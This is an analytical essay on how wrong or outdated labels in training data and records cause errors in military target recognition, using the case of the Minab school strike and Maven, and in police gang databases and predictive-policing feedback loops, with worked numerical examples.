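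A model can have a low recognition rate even if its training labels are correct. One trained on perfectly labelled video from Afghanistan, where the ground was dusty and yellow, could fail in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle, because its training video contained no jungle. The early software also labelled clouds as flying school buses, but those errors were in its output. Before blaming the training labels, an engineer would have to check them against the images and find mistakes.

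One problem in Ukraine was that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. This looks like a labelling question, because an annotator has to decide whether such a wreck is a "tank". It is one for counting losses, but not for choosing the next target. If the instructions don't cover the case, annotators will label it differently, and looking more carefully at the image won't settle which label is right.

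US forces retrained their models for the unfamiliar setting. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the models were not adapted to snow or tanks in February 2022. The military gathered more satellite pictures and had its contractors improve the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks that was trying to reach Kyiv. The labels must have been unusually reliable, since everybody knew whose tanks they were. But the pictures showed tanks in only one situation, so a model trained on little else could learn to associate tanks with lines of vehicles on roads, and then miss one parked under trees.

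### Labels that the model proposes

Having a model draw boxes for a person to approve is faster than drawing them by hand. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* mentions that users can validate labels made by Maven's AI. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

If engineers trained the next model on such approvals, they would create a feedback loop. A person who approves boxes at that speed will let some wrong ones through, and these will become training examples that appear to have been checked by a human. The objects that the model missed are a bigger problem, because a reviewer can only approve boxes that the model drew. If the model finds 60 of 100 tanks, the other 40 enter the next training set as background, even if the officer judges all 60 boxes correctly.

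Somebody could prevent this by having annotators search a random sample of images without seeing the model's boxes.

### Random swaps and lookalikes

Radar pictures are harder to label by eye. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes and works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. Researchers often use the MSTAR collection, for which a Sandia National Laboratories radar recorded ten types of military vehicle from all sides. The people who made it knew which vehicle the radar was recording, so researchers studying label errors have to add them.

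*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses MSTAR to test a training method meant to withstand wrong labels. The method combines features that a neural network learns with features that describe how the vehicle scatters radar waves. A computer can calculate the scattering features from the image without the label, which is a plausible reason to rely on them when labels are wrong.

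The experimenters also made the images harder to recognize. In one test they trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and tested at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. In another they added random grain to the images. Researchers also call this grain "noise", but unlike label noise, it makes an image harder to learn from without making its label wrong. A model can easily learn the wrong answer from a sharp image with a wrong label.

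How much accuracy a model loses in such a test depends heavily on which wrong labels the experimenters choose. With ten vehicle types, if they replace a share η of each type's labels with the other nine types at random, each wrong type gets η/9 of the labels, and the correct label remains the most common as long as η is below 90%. If they instead always use the type that looks most similar, that type gets all the wrong labels, and the correct label is the most common only while η is below 50%.

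| Wrong labels | Correct type's share | Each wrong type's share, random swaps | Lookalike's share, lookalike confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 60% |

Random labeling errors and confusion between lookalike vehicles differ more in their effects when there are few images. Suppose the training set has 20 images of one vehicle from a certain angle, and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the errors are spread randomly across the other vehicle types, the chance that any wrong type gets at least as many labels as the correct one is less than one in a thousand. If the errors all name the same lookalike, it gets more labels than the correct type about 13% of the time.

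Many robust training methods give less weight to labels that strongly disagree with the model's predictions. A network tends to learn common patterns first, so if it has learned to recognise tanks and a picture of a tank is labelled "lorry", the label is probably wrong. This works well when labels are swapped at random. If two vehicles look nearly the same, neither label disagrees strongly with the model's prediction, so the method has little basis for identifying the wrong one. A high tolerance for random swaps on MSTAR would therefore be weak evidence that a method can handle labels from tired analysts, who probably mostly confuse vehicles that look alike.

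Lookalike confusion can still do less harm than random swaps, depending on what the officer wants to know. Suppose two of the ten types are tanks, all types are equally common and 20% of the labels are wrong. If annotators only ever confuse the two tanks with each other, an engineer can merge them into one class and every "tank" label will be on a tank. With random swaps, about 18% of the "tank" labels will be on something else. The worrying confusions are between objects that the person acting on the result would treat differently, such as a rocket launcher and a lorry carrying pipes. MSTAR can't be used to measure how often analysts make that mistake in real radar pictures.

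### Decoys and camouflage

An annotator can describe an image accurately and still be wrong about what was there. If a drone over Ukraine films a wooden copy of a rocket launcher and a trained model classifies it as real, the model has made an error, but its training labels may all be correct. Engineers can collect images of the copy, label them "decoy" and retrain the model.

If an annotator labels a wooden decoy "launcher", the false label goes into the training data. In a hypothetical set of 100 objects that look like launchers, 70 are real and 30 are decoys. The real ones are warm in infrared pictures and have tyre tracks leading up to them, while the decoys are cold and have none. With correct labels, the model can learn to tell them apart. If the annotators have labelled all 100 "launcher", it learns to ignore warmth and tracks and will score a decoy as highly as a real launcher, even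 though the pictures contain enough information to separate them.

Mislabelled decoys can also cause errors on objects that nobody built as decoys. A model that has learned to classify a cold wooden frame as a launcher may also give a high score to a stack of timber on a trailer, just as a model trained on mislabelled traders gives high scores to other traders.

An Army exercise shows how easily such a label could arise. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, soldiers used commercial satellite pictures and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank at Fort Liberty, then passed its position to a Marine missile system, which hit it. The algorithm was right because the inflatable was the exercise's target. If someone had saved the picture as a training example of a tank, the label would have been false, but nothing in the article suggests that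 anyone did.

Camouflage causes the opposite error, in which a real launcher gets no box. Suppose that the training images contain 400 launchers under netting and that the annotators find only 100 of them. If the model can't tell the launchers they found from the ones they missed, it will give all 400 a score of about 0.25, because only a quarter of them are labeled as launchers. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector will find none of them, although the annotators found a quarter. A lower threshold would detect them but also produce many false alarms.

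People who build decoys usually want the enemy to waste missiles, and the false labels are a by-product, whereas researchers have planted triggers in radar images to corrupt a model on purpose. But decoy builders will presumably copy whatever the enemy most wants to hit, so the labels will still be least reliable for the objects that matter most.

### Strike video as training data

Ukraine has more combat video than annotators could watch. Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (December 2024) described millions of hours of drone footage that developers could use to train AI. One collection comes from OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drones. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said it had stored over two million hours since 2022. Gizmodo reports that OCHI's makers built it to show commanders the feeds of all nearby crews on one screen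 and only later realised that the recordings could train AI.

Some of this footage has reached the companies that label images for the United States. In June 2026, Enabled Intelligence, which holds the Sequoia contract, began offering half a million hours of Ukrainian combat video for AI training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

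Someone has to label each video by deciding what it shows. The obvious shortcut is to use what the crew reported at the time, such as "launcher destroyed". That report has some value, because the crew knew the area and may have watched the object for an hour. But the attack itself shows only that they believed the object was a target. If a drone carries the explosive itself, its video also stops at impact, before anyone can see whether the wreckage is steel or the wood of a decoy. A second drone that films the wreck can provide a much better label.

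Rewards for confirmed hits could make the reports worse. Suppose crews attack 100 objects that look like launchers. Sixty are real, 25 turn out to be wooden decoys, and 15 are decoys that burn too completely for anyone to tell. Crews that get a bonus for each launcher have a reason to claim the uncertain ones. If they claim all 15, the file will contain 75 "launchers", of which 20% are false. Crews also have no reason to upload the videos of the 25 wooden decoys, which an engineer would most want because those decoys have been identified for certain. An officer who checks the submitted videos can reject unclear ones, but the file will still lack the videos that crews didn't upload.

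This is an inference from the incentives, not evidence that Ukrainian crews behave this way. Crews also have a strong reason to be honest, since they may have to face a launcher that someone has wrongly reported as destroyed. An investigator could measure the effect by taking a random sample of flights from the drones' own logs, including flights for which the crew claimed nothing, and comparing the claims with pictures of the same spot taken by someone else.

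## The Minab school strike: a label that had gone out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The label seems to have been correct when it was entered, but part of the compound later became a school and nobody updated the records.

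The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica, and the next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. Most of the details come from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on people directly involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

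Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN investigators' figure as 157. The Iranian figures are higher and conflict with one another. State media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iran's Press TV, gives 168 dead, including 123 children. Mehr News Agency's *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. Somebody may have mistaken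 a total of 168 for a count of children, or the reverse.

### How a true label became false

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that builders had finished the walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

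In 2019 a US analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the remark was useless to planners. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The fabrication notice about the Iraqi exile's report was useless for a similar reason, because nobody had attached it to the report.

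The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but its age may not have been the main problem. Pictures from about 2019 would already have shown the fence and, if they were sharp enough, the playground. To catch the change, somebody still had to compare them with older pictures or ask whether the site was still a base. An analyst who opens a record marked "naval facility" and sees a walled yard can easily assume the yard belongs to the facility.

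Besides the evidence in the imagery, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

### The target database and its delayed replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, keeps the official record of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The agency is replacing it with an automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

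At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst can therefore do careful work in one system while a planner reads older information in another. Linking the databases would help only if someone also had to reopen an entry when a remark conflicted with it.

Copying an outdated label into a newer database doesn't correct it. Straight Arrow News describes the outdated intelligence as coming from both MIDB and MARS. If engineers copy a record from one system to the other, the copy has a recent date even if nobody has looked at the building for ten years. The record needs a separate field for the date someone last confirmed the building's use with new evidence.

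### How fast labels go bad

Suppose that 1% of military sites change use each year. (This rate is invented.) Of 1,000 labels that are correct today, 990 will still be correct after one year and about 980 after two. If a is the share of sites that change use each year, then after t years

share of labels that are wrong = 1 − (1 − a)^t.

With a = 0.01 and t = 10, this gives 9.6%, or about 96 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects an entry and that no site returns to its old use. Small differences in the yearly rate add up over a decade or two:

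| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 5 years | Wrong after 10 years | Wrong after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 45.6% |

CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. But analysts had refreshed some of the records, and nobody has published the real rate of change, so this doesn't establish that 96 of the first 1,000 targets were wrong.

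The rate also varies from site to site. A radar station on a mountain will probably remain one, while a barracks at the edge of a growing town may become flats, a clinic or a school. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 sites are remote and change use at 0.5% a year, while the other 100 are in towns and change at 5.5%. The average is still 1% in the first year. After ten years, 44 of the remote labels and 43 of the town labels are wrong. The town sites make up a tenth of the records but about half of the errors, and they are also the sites where a strike is most likely to kill civilians.

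An agency with little time can use this to choose what to check. It will find about nine false labels if it checks 100 of these records at random, and 43 if it checks the 100 sites in towns.

### Warnings and skipped checks

The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that some records needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed them, according to CNN's sources. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

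Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until last. This order makes sense for finding targets, because a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's occupants can change while its coordinates stay correct, so an old record may still give the right location but no longer justify a strike.

An alert based only on age also has low precision. At the invented rate of 1% a year, nine out of ten alerts on ten-year-old records would concern sites that had not changed. If officers each investigated ten such alerts, more than a third of them would find nothing wrong in any of the ten, and they might start to see the alerts as a nuisance. There is no evidence that this happened at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. The risk of annoying officers would also be a poor reason to skip the check, since a needless check takes only some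 of an analyst's time, while failing to identify a school can lead to more than a hundred deaths.

US doctrine includes a further, optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. The Decoder relays a former senior intelligence official's comment that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

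Civilian-harm specialists might also have noticed the school. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of these teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. The officials involved in the inquiry said none of the specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the group out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, since specialists who started from the same false record might have mapped the homes around the "base" without questioning whether it was one.

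### What Maven did with the record

Palantir's Maven Smart System includes the image recognition trained on annotators' boxes, but planners in the Iran campaign also used it to manage targets. It combines more than 150 data inputs. According to CSIS, a user in the Pentagon's public demonstrations selects a target, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and monitors its effects. Albergotti adds that the system uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the system helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

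The Minab record went into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The IRGC's naval division was a high priority for Centcom, so besides keeping the school on the list of possible targets, the false naval label may have made it look especially important to strike.

This record was an input, and no public evidence shows that anyone trained a model on it or that image-recognition software classified the school as a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

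If an engineer did train a model on such a record, the result would depend on the picture paired with it. The label "naval facility" would be correct for a picture taken when the building belonged to the base. With a picture from 2018, the same label would teach the model that painted walls and a playground are signs of a naval facility, and the model might then score other schools near bases as military. So a stale label can still be good training data if the engineer keeps its date, but a commander choosing targets needs to know what the building is today.

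The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Their reason is unclear, though the alerts that CNN reported in the target-development platform may explain it. It is not public whether those alerts also appeared in Maven. If they didn't, a planner would have seen an entry with no warning and could have assumed that it had passed a check. If they did, the staff were right to expect a warning and somebody overrode it. Engineers could fix the first problem by showing the alerts in Maven, but the second would require a rule that stops commanders from approving a flagged target until someone has checked it.

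Speed made either problem worse. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Defense One (2026) argued that the strike was a sign that targeting was moving faster than humans could validate it. If comparing old and new pictures of a site takes half an hour, checking a thousand sites would take 500 hours, or two ten-hour days for 25 analysts, however quickly the software produced the list. That would be burdensome but possible for a command preparing for war.

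### Whom the different accounts blame

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said people had built the target list over decades, missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and failed to find or record public information about the school. They thought AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because software can compare pictures pixel by pixel and search far more documents than an analyst can.

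That may be true of software that someone has set to look for changes. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets a day or two before the strike and sent any anomaly for such a comparison, but the sources did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. The tools that staff actually used processed the false record without catching the error, and the existence of another tool that could have caught it is no defence of the ones they used.

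The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September had taken part in the inquiry, so they were closer to the evidence. They described small failures that added up, including old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts in civilian protection and overreliance on AI. Their account is consistent with the earlier one about where the false label came from, and adds that some staff trusted the software to do a check that it apparently did not do. Until the Pentagon releases the report, outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave to each failure.

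Palantir responded that other people are responsible for the data in the system and for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It added that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use such tools often understand them differently from how the contracts define them. Palantir's statement leaves open whether Maven's users knew that the software would not check the data.

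Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. This seems to fit the public evidence best. The false label predated the Maven planning system's role in this war by years, and a slower campaign could have hit the same school. But a planner who assembles a target file by hand has more chances to notice its date.

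Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said the command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds all states. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so their planners had more opportunity to check a fixed building than soldiers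 under fire would have.

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had failed in this duty at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Iran has since begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to a Press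 TV report carried by Sputnik.

### What Central Command changed

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

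Nobody has published how many anomalies these checks caught, how many of those were real errors, or how many errors the checks missed. They should work best with evidence independent of the old record, such as a street map or a school's business listing. If the software compares an old label only with reports that repeat it, it will find no inconsistency. An enemy who learns that a public listing can remove a site from the target list has a reason to register a barracks as a clinic, so a listing is better used to send a site to an analyst than to clear it automatically.

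Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from one strike plan, the false entry stays in the database until somebody corrects it there. Until then, another planner could use it, or an engineer could export it as training data. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

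A thorough review after a strike can also expose errors in the database. The military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage by early July and that Centcom had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

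The investigators submitted their report to Centcom in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No news outlet appears to have reported its release by late November. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. In October, the Pentagon still said the investigation was ongoing.

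## Police gang databases and crime prediction: falsified records and feedback

The label on the Minab school was probably accurate when somebody entered it. In Los Angeles, prosecutors accused police officers of entering gang labels that were false from the start. The officers wore body cameras, so outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail. Crime prediction software is also trained on police records, and researchers have used it to study feedback loops, in which a model's output determines which new labels people collect.

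### Missing paperwork in CalGang

CalGang is a database in which California's police agencies share the names of suspected gang members and their associates. In November 2015 it listed more than 150,000 people. To enter someone as a gang member, an officer generally needed two of ten criteria, such as gang tattoos or being seen with gang members already in the database. The most common criterion, used in 58% of first entries, was that the person had admitted to being in a gang.

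In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor checked the records of 100 people, 25 from each of four agencies. For every criterion, the auditors looked for a supporting document, such as an arrest report or an officer's field notes.

| Criterion | Entries checked | Without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to being a gang member | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Arrested for an offence typical of gangs | 70 | 29 (41%) |
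| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Has gang tattoos | 104 | 16 (15%) |
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| All ten criteria | 563 | 131 (23%) |

Only 13 of the 100 people had too little support to be in the database at all. Most met several criteria, so they could lose one or two and still qualify. The extra criteria offer less protection against error than they appear to, because "seen with documented gang members" depends on other people's labels. If one man's entry is false, friends seen with him still meet one of the two criteria needed for their own entries, and the error can spread through the database without any machine learning.

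Some entries contradicted their source documents. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office recorded that one man had admitted gang membership in a jail interview, but in that interview he had said he was not currently a member and had asked not to be housed with that gang. The auditors also found 42 people who, according to their records, were less than a year old when they were entered, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". The ages presumably result from mistyped dates. More than 250 people had removal dates over a century away, although the rules called for removal after five years without new evidence.

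Missing paperwork doesn't prove that somebody was not in a gang, and Sonoma disputed the findings. The 13% also can't be applied to the whole database, because the auditors sampled 25 people from each agency regardless of its size. More fundamentally, the auditors compared records with other records, so a database entry would pass if it matched field notes that an officer had invented. Los Angeles had adequate support for 23 of its 25 people, but this doesn't show that the field notes were true.

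### Falsified cards in Los Angeles

Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) officers filled in cards after street interviews, and the department used the cards to add names to the CalGang database. In early 2019, a mother in Van Nuys received a letter saying the police had identified her son as a gang member, and she complained at a police station. A supervisor watched the body-camera video and found that the officer's account was inaccurate. The department removed her son from the database and began an investigation.

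Police might easily have failed to send the letter. Since 2014, state law had required agencies to notify juveniles and their parents before adding the juvenile to a gang database, but the California State Auditor found that police in Los Angeles and Santa Ana had failed to give proper notice for more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records it reviewed.

In July 2020 prosecutors charged three officers of the elite Metropolitan Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 LAPD officers charged with falsifying records* (2020). They alleged that Braxton Shaw had falsified 43 cards and the other two had falsified nine more, by writing that people had admitted gang membership when the video showed no admission or an explicit denial. The officers also allegedly recorded more than a dozen gang members who did not exist. Prosecutors charged three more officers that October.

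The department counted interviews with gang members as one measure of an officer's productivity. The division made up about 4% of the force but issued more than 20% of the department's cards over 18 months. Two officers whom prosecutors investigated but did not charge later sued, alleging that commanders enforced an unofficial quota and punished those who missed it. Even without a quota, the acknowledged productivity measure rewarded officers for labeling someone a gang member whether or not the label was true, much as a bounty rewards an informant.

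Most of the criminal charges were then dismissed or dropped. The Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022) reports that Judge Michael Pastor dismissed the charges against three officers because the department had no clear definition of "self-admitted". He concluded that its policies allowed officers to treat tattoos and behaviour as an admission. Prosecutors found evidence that supervisors had "taught and condoned" relying on information that was on neither the card nor the video, and they declined to charge 25 other officers. NBC Los Angeles reported that prosecutors also dropped the charges against Shaw's two colleagues because they could not prove specific intent to falsify evidence.

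Shaw pleaded no contest to six felony counts of filing a false report, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. His lawyer had argued that Shaw relied on information from other officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024). The judge sentenced him to two years' probation and 250 hours of community service, and Shaw gave up his police certification, MyNewsLA reported.

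Intent decides whether an officer committed a crime, but it matters to someone who uses the records later mainly because it affects where the errors are. An engineer can remove the cards of a single officer who invented admissions, but if supervisors taught a whole division to count a tattoo as an admission, the errors are in everybody's cards. Some of the people labelled under that rule may really have been gang members, but recording that they had "admitted" it made the evidence against them look much stronger than it was.

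After the LAPD's own audit confirmed false entries, the department left CalGang, and the state cut off access to every record the department had entered, without trying to separate the good ones from the bad. Those records made up nearly a quarter of the database's roughly 78,000, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra Restricts Access to LAPD-Generated CalGang Records* (2020). The first three officers were accused over only 52 cards, but the state's decision removed more than 18,000 records from use, many of them presumably accurate. The state could act quickly because each record showed which agency had entered it. False labels had already done harm elsewhere. In December 2020 a judge dismissed 15 criminal cases whose outcome had rested on the word of three of the accused officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving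 LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020).

CalGang had shrunk to 9,948 records by September 2025. The California Department of Justice now audits it under rules adopted in October 2020. It removes adults after five years and minors after three, unless new contacts with the police show that they still meet the criteria. These rules cover only shared databases. CalMatters describes a 2026 bill that would extend them to every police gang database in the state. The bill stalled in committee in May.

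### How a police record becomes a label

CalGang's errors were in records that officers looked up. Crime-prediction software learns from police records, so their errors can end up in its training labels. PredPol, a program that the LAPD and other departments have used, takes the type, place and time of past crimes and predicts where the next ones will happen, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* explains. Its designers borrowed the method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely:

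expected crimes in a place = its usual level + a boost from each recent crime there, which fades with time.

Crime prediction software can only count recorded crimes, so a street with no records looks safe whether no crime happened there or crimes there went unrecorded. This is another case of positive-unlabelled learning, and the chance that a crime is recorded depends on where the police were that day.

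In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for police departments that used or tried crime prediction software while under federal investigations or court settlements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They found at least thirteen, according to Boing Boing. Richardson told MuckRock that in four of them, they could not establish a direct connection between the software and records tainted by these practices, because too little was public about the software or about which data the departments shared.

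The paper documents that unlawful policing and prediction software overlapped. It infers that the software's forecasts were wrong as a result, and states this conditionally, saying that if data from unlawful policing inform a system, the system cannot escape the legacy of that policing. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the error would be. A department that makes unlawful stops all over a city would distort its crime map less than one that makes them in a single neighbourhood.

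### The Oakland simulation

Estimating the size of the error requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public-health survey data to create a synthetic population of likely drug users and estimate drug use in each part of the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's 2010 drug-crime records and found that it would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

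*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compares two districts in this dataset. The district with the most police records had 609 recorded drug incidents, while a randomly chosen district had seven. Estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. The first district therefore had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

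Drug use at home differs from drug crime in the street, so part of the gap could come from dealing. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's organisation, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that one of the simulation's results doesn't depend on the estimates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the algorithm recommended those places more and more.

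### Several rounds of the loop

Ensign and colleagues explained this feedback with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents a recorded crime in district B. Every day somebody draws a ball to decide which district the only police officer goes to, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added.

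In this invented example, the two districts have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. Each week the police send out 100 patrols, and half the patrols in each district find a crime. The table compares splitting the patrols in proportion to the records, as in the urn, with sending every patrol to the district that has more records.

| Week | Records in A and B, proportional patrols | A's share | Records in A and B, all patrols to the leader | A's share |
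|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 3 | 150 and 100 | 60% | 210 and 40 | 84% |

With proportional patrols, the gap grows from 20 records to 50, which looks like mounting evidence that A is more dangerous. On average, A's share stays at 60% rather than moving towards the correct 50%. The share varies by chance in the early rounds, and Ensign and colleagues show that it then settles at a random value whose likely range depends only on the starting counts. If the counts start at 60 and 40, A's share will nearly always end between about 50% and 70%, but if they start at six and four, it could easily end anywhere from 30% to 86%.

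The urn model behaves worse if the true crime rates differ at all. Ensign and colleagues prove that with a 10% chance of finding crime in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets every patrol. But if both districts start with 100 records and we ignore random variation, their equations imply that B gets 60% of the patrols after about 14,000 recorded crimes and 90% only after more than three trillion. The theorem alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a small difference in crime rates to draw nearly all patrols to one district in a real city.

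The problem becomes more relevant in practice when districts differ more and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn for 1,000 days with the Oakland figures, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day because PredPol also favours recent data. The district with the most drug use should have received 57% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61% when paired with the random district, but it ended up with all of them in both cases.

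A department that checked such forecasts against its own new records would find them accurate, because the patrols would have produced those records. The NSA's test of SKYNET had a similar weakness, because it compared the scores with phones the agency already suspected.

### Correcting for where the police went

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from districts that police visit more often. If officers spend 90 days in district A and ten in district B and find one crime a day in each, the raw records show 90 crimes in A and ten in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each, so the districts correctly look the same. The department could instead keep every record and give more weight to those from rarely visited districts, as survey statisticians do with people they were unlikely to sample.

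The filter worked in the urn model, and also when Ensign and colleagues applied it to the data going into PredPol. They simulated a year of policing 300 times. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. With it, the share was still noisy but stayed around the correct value.

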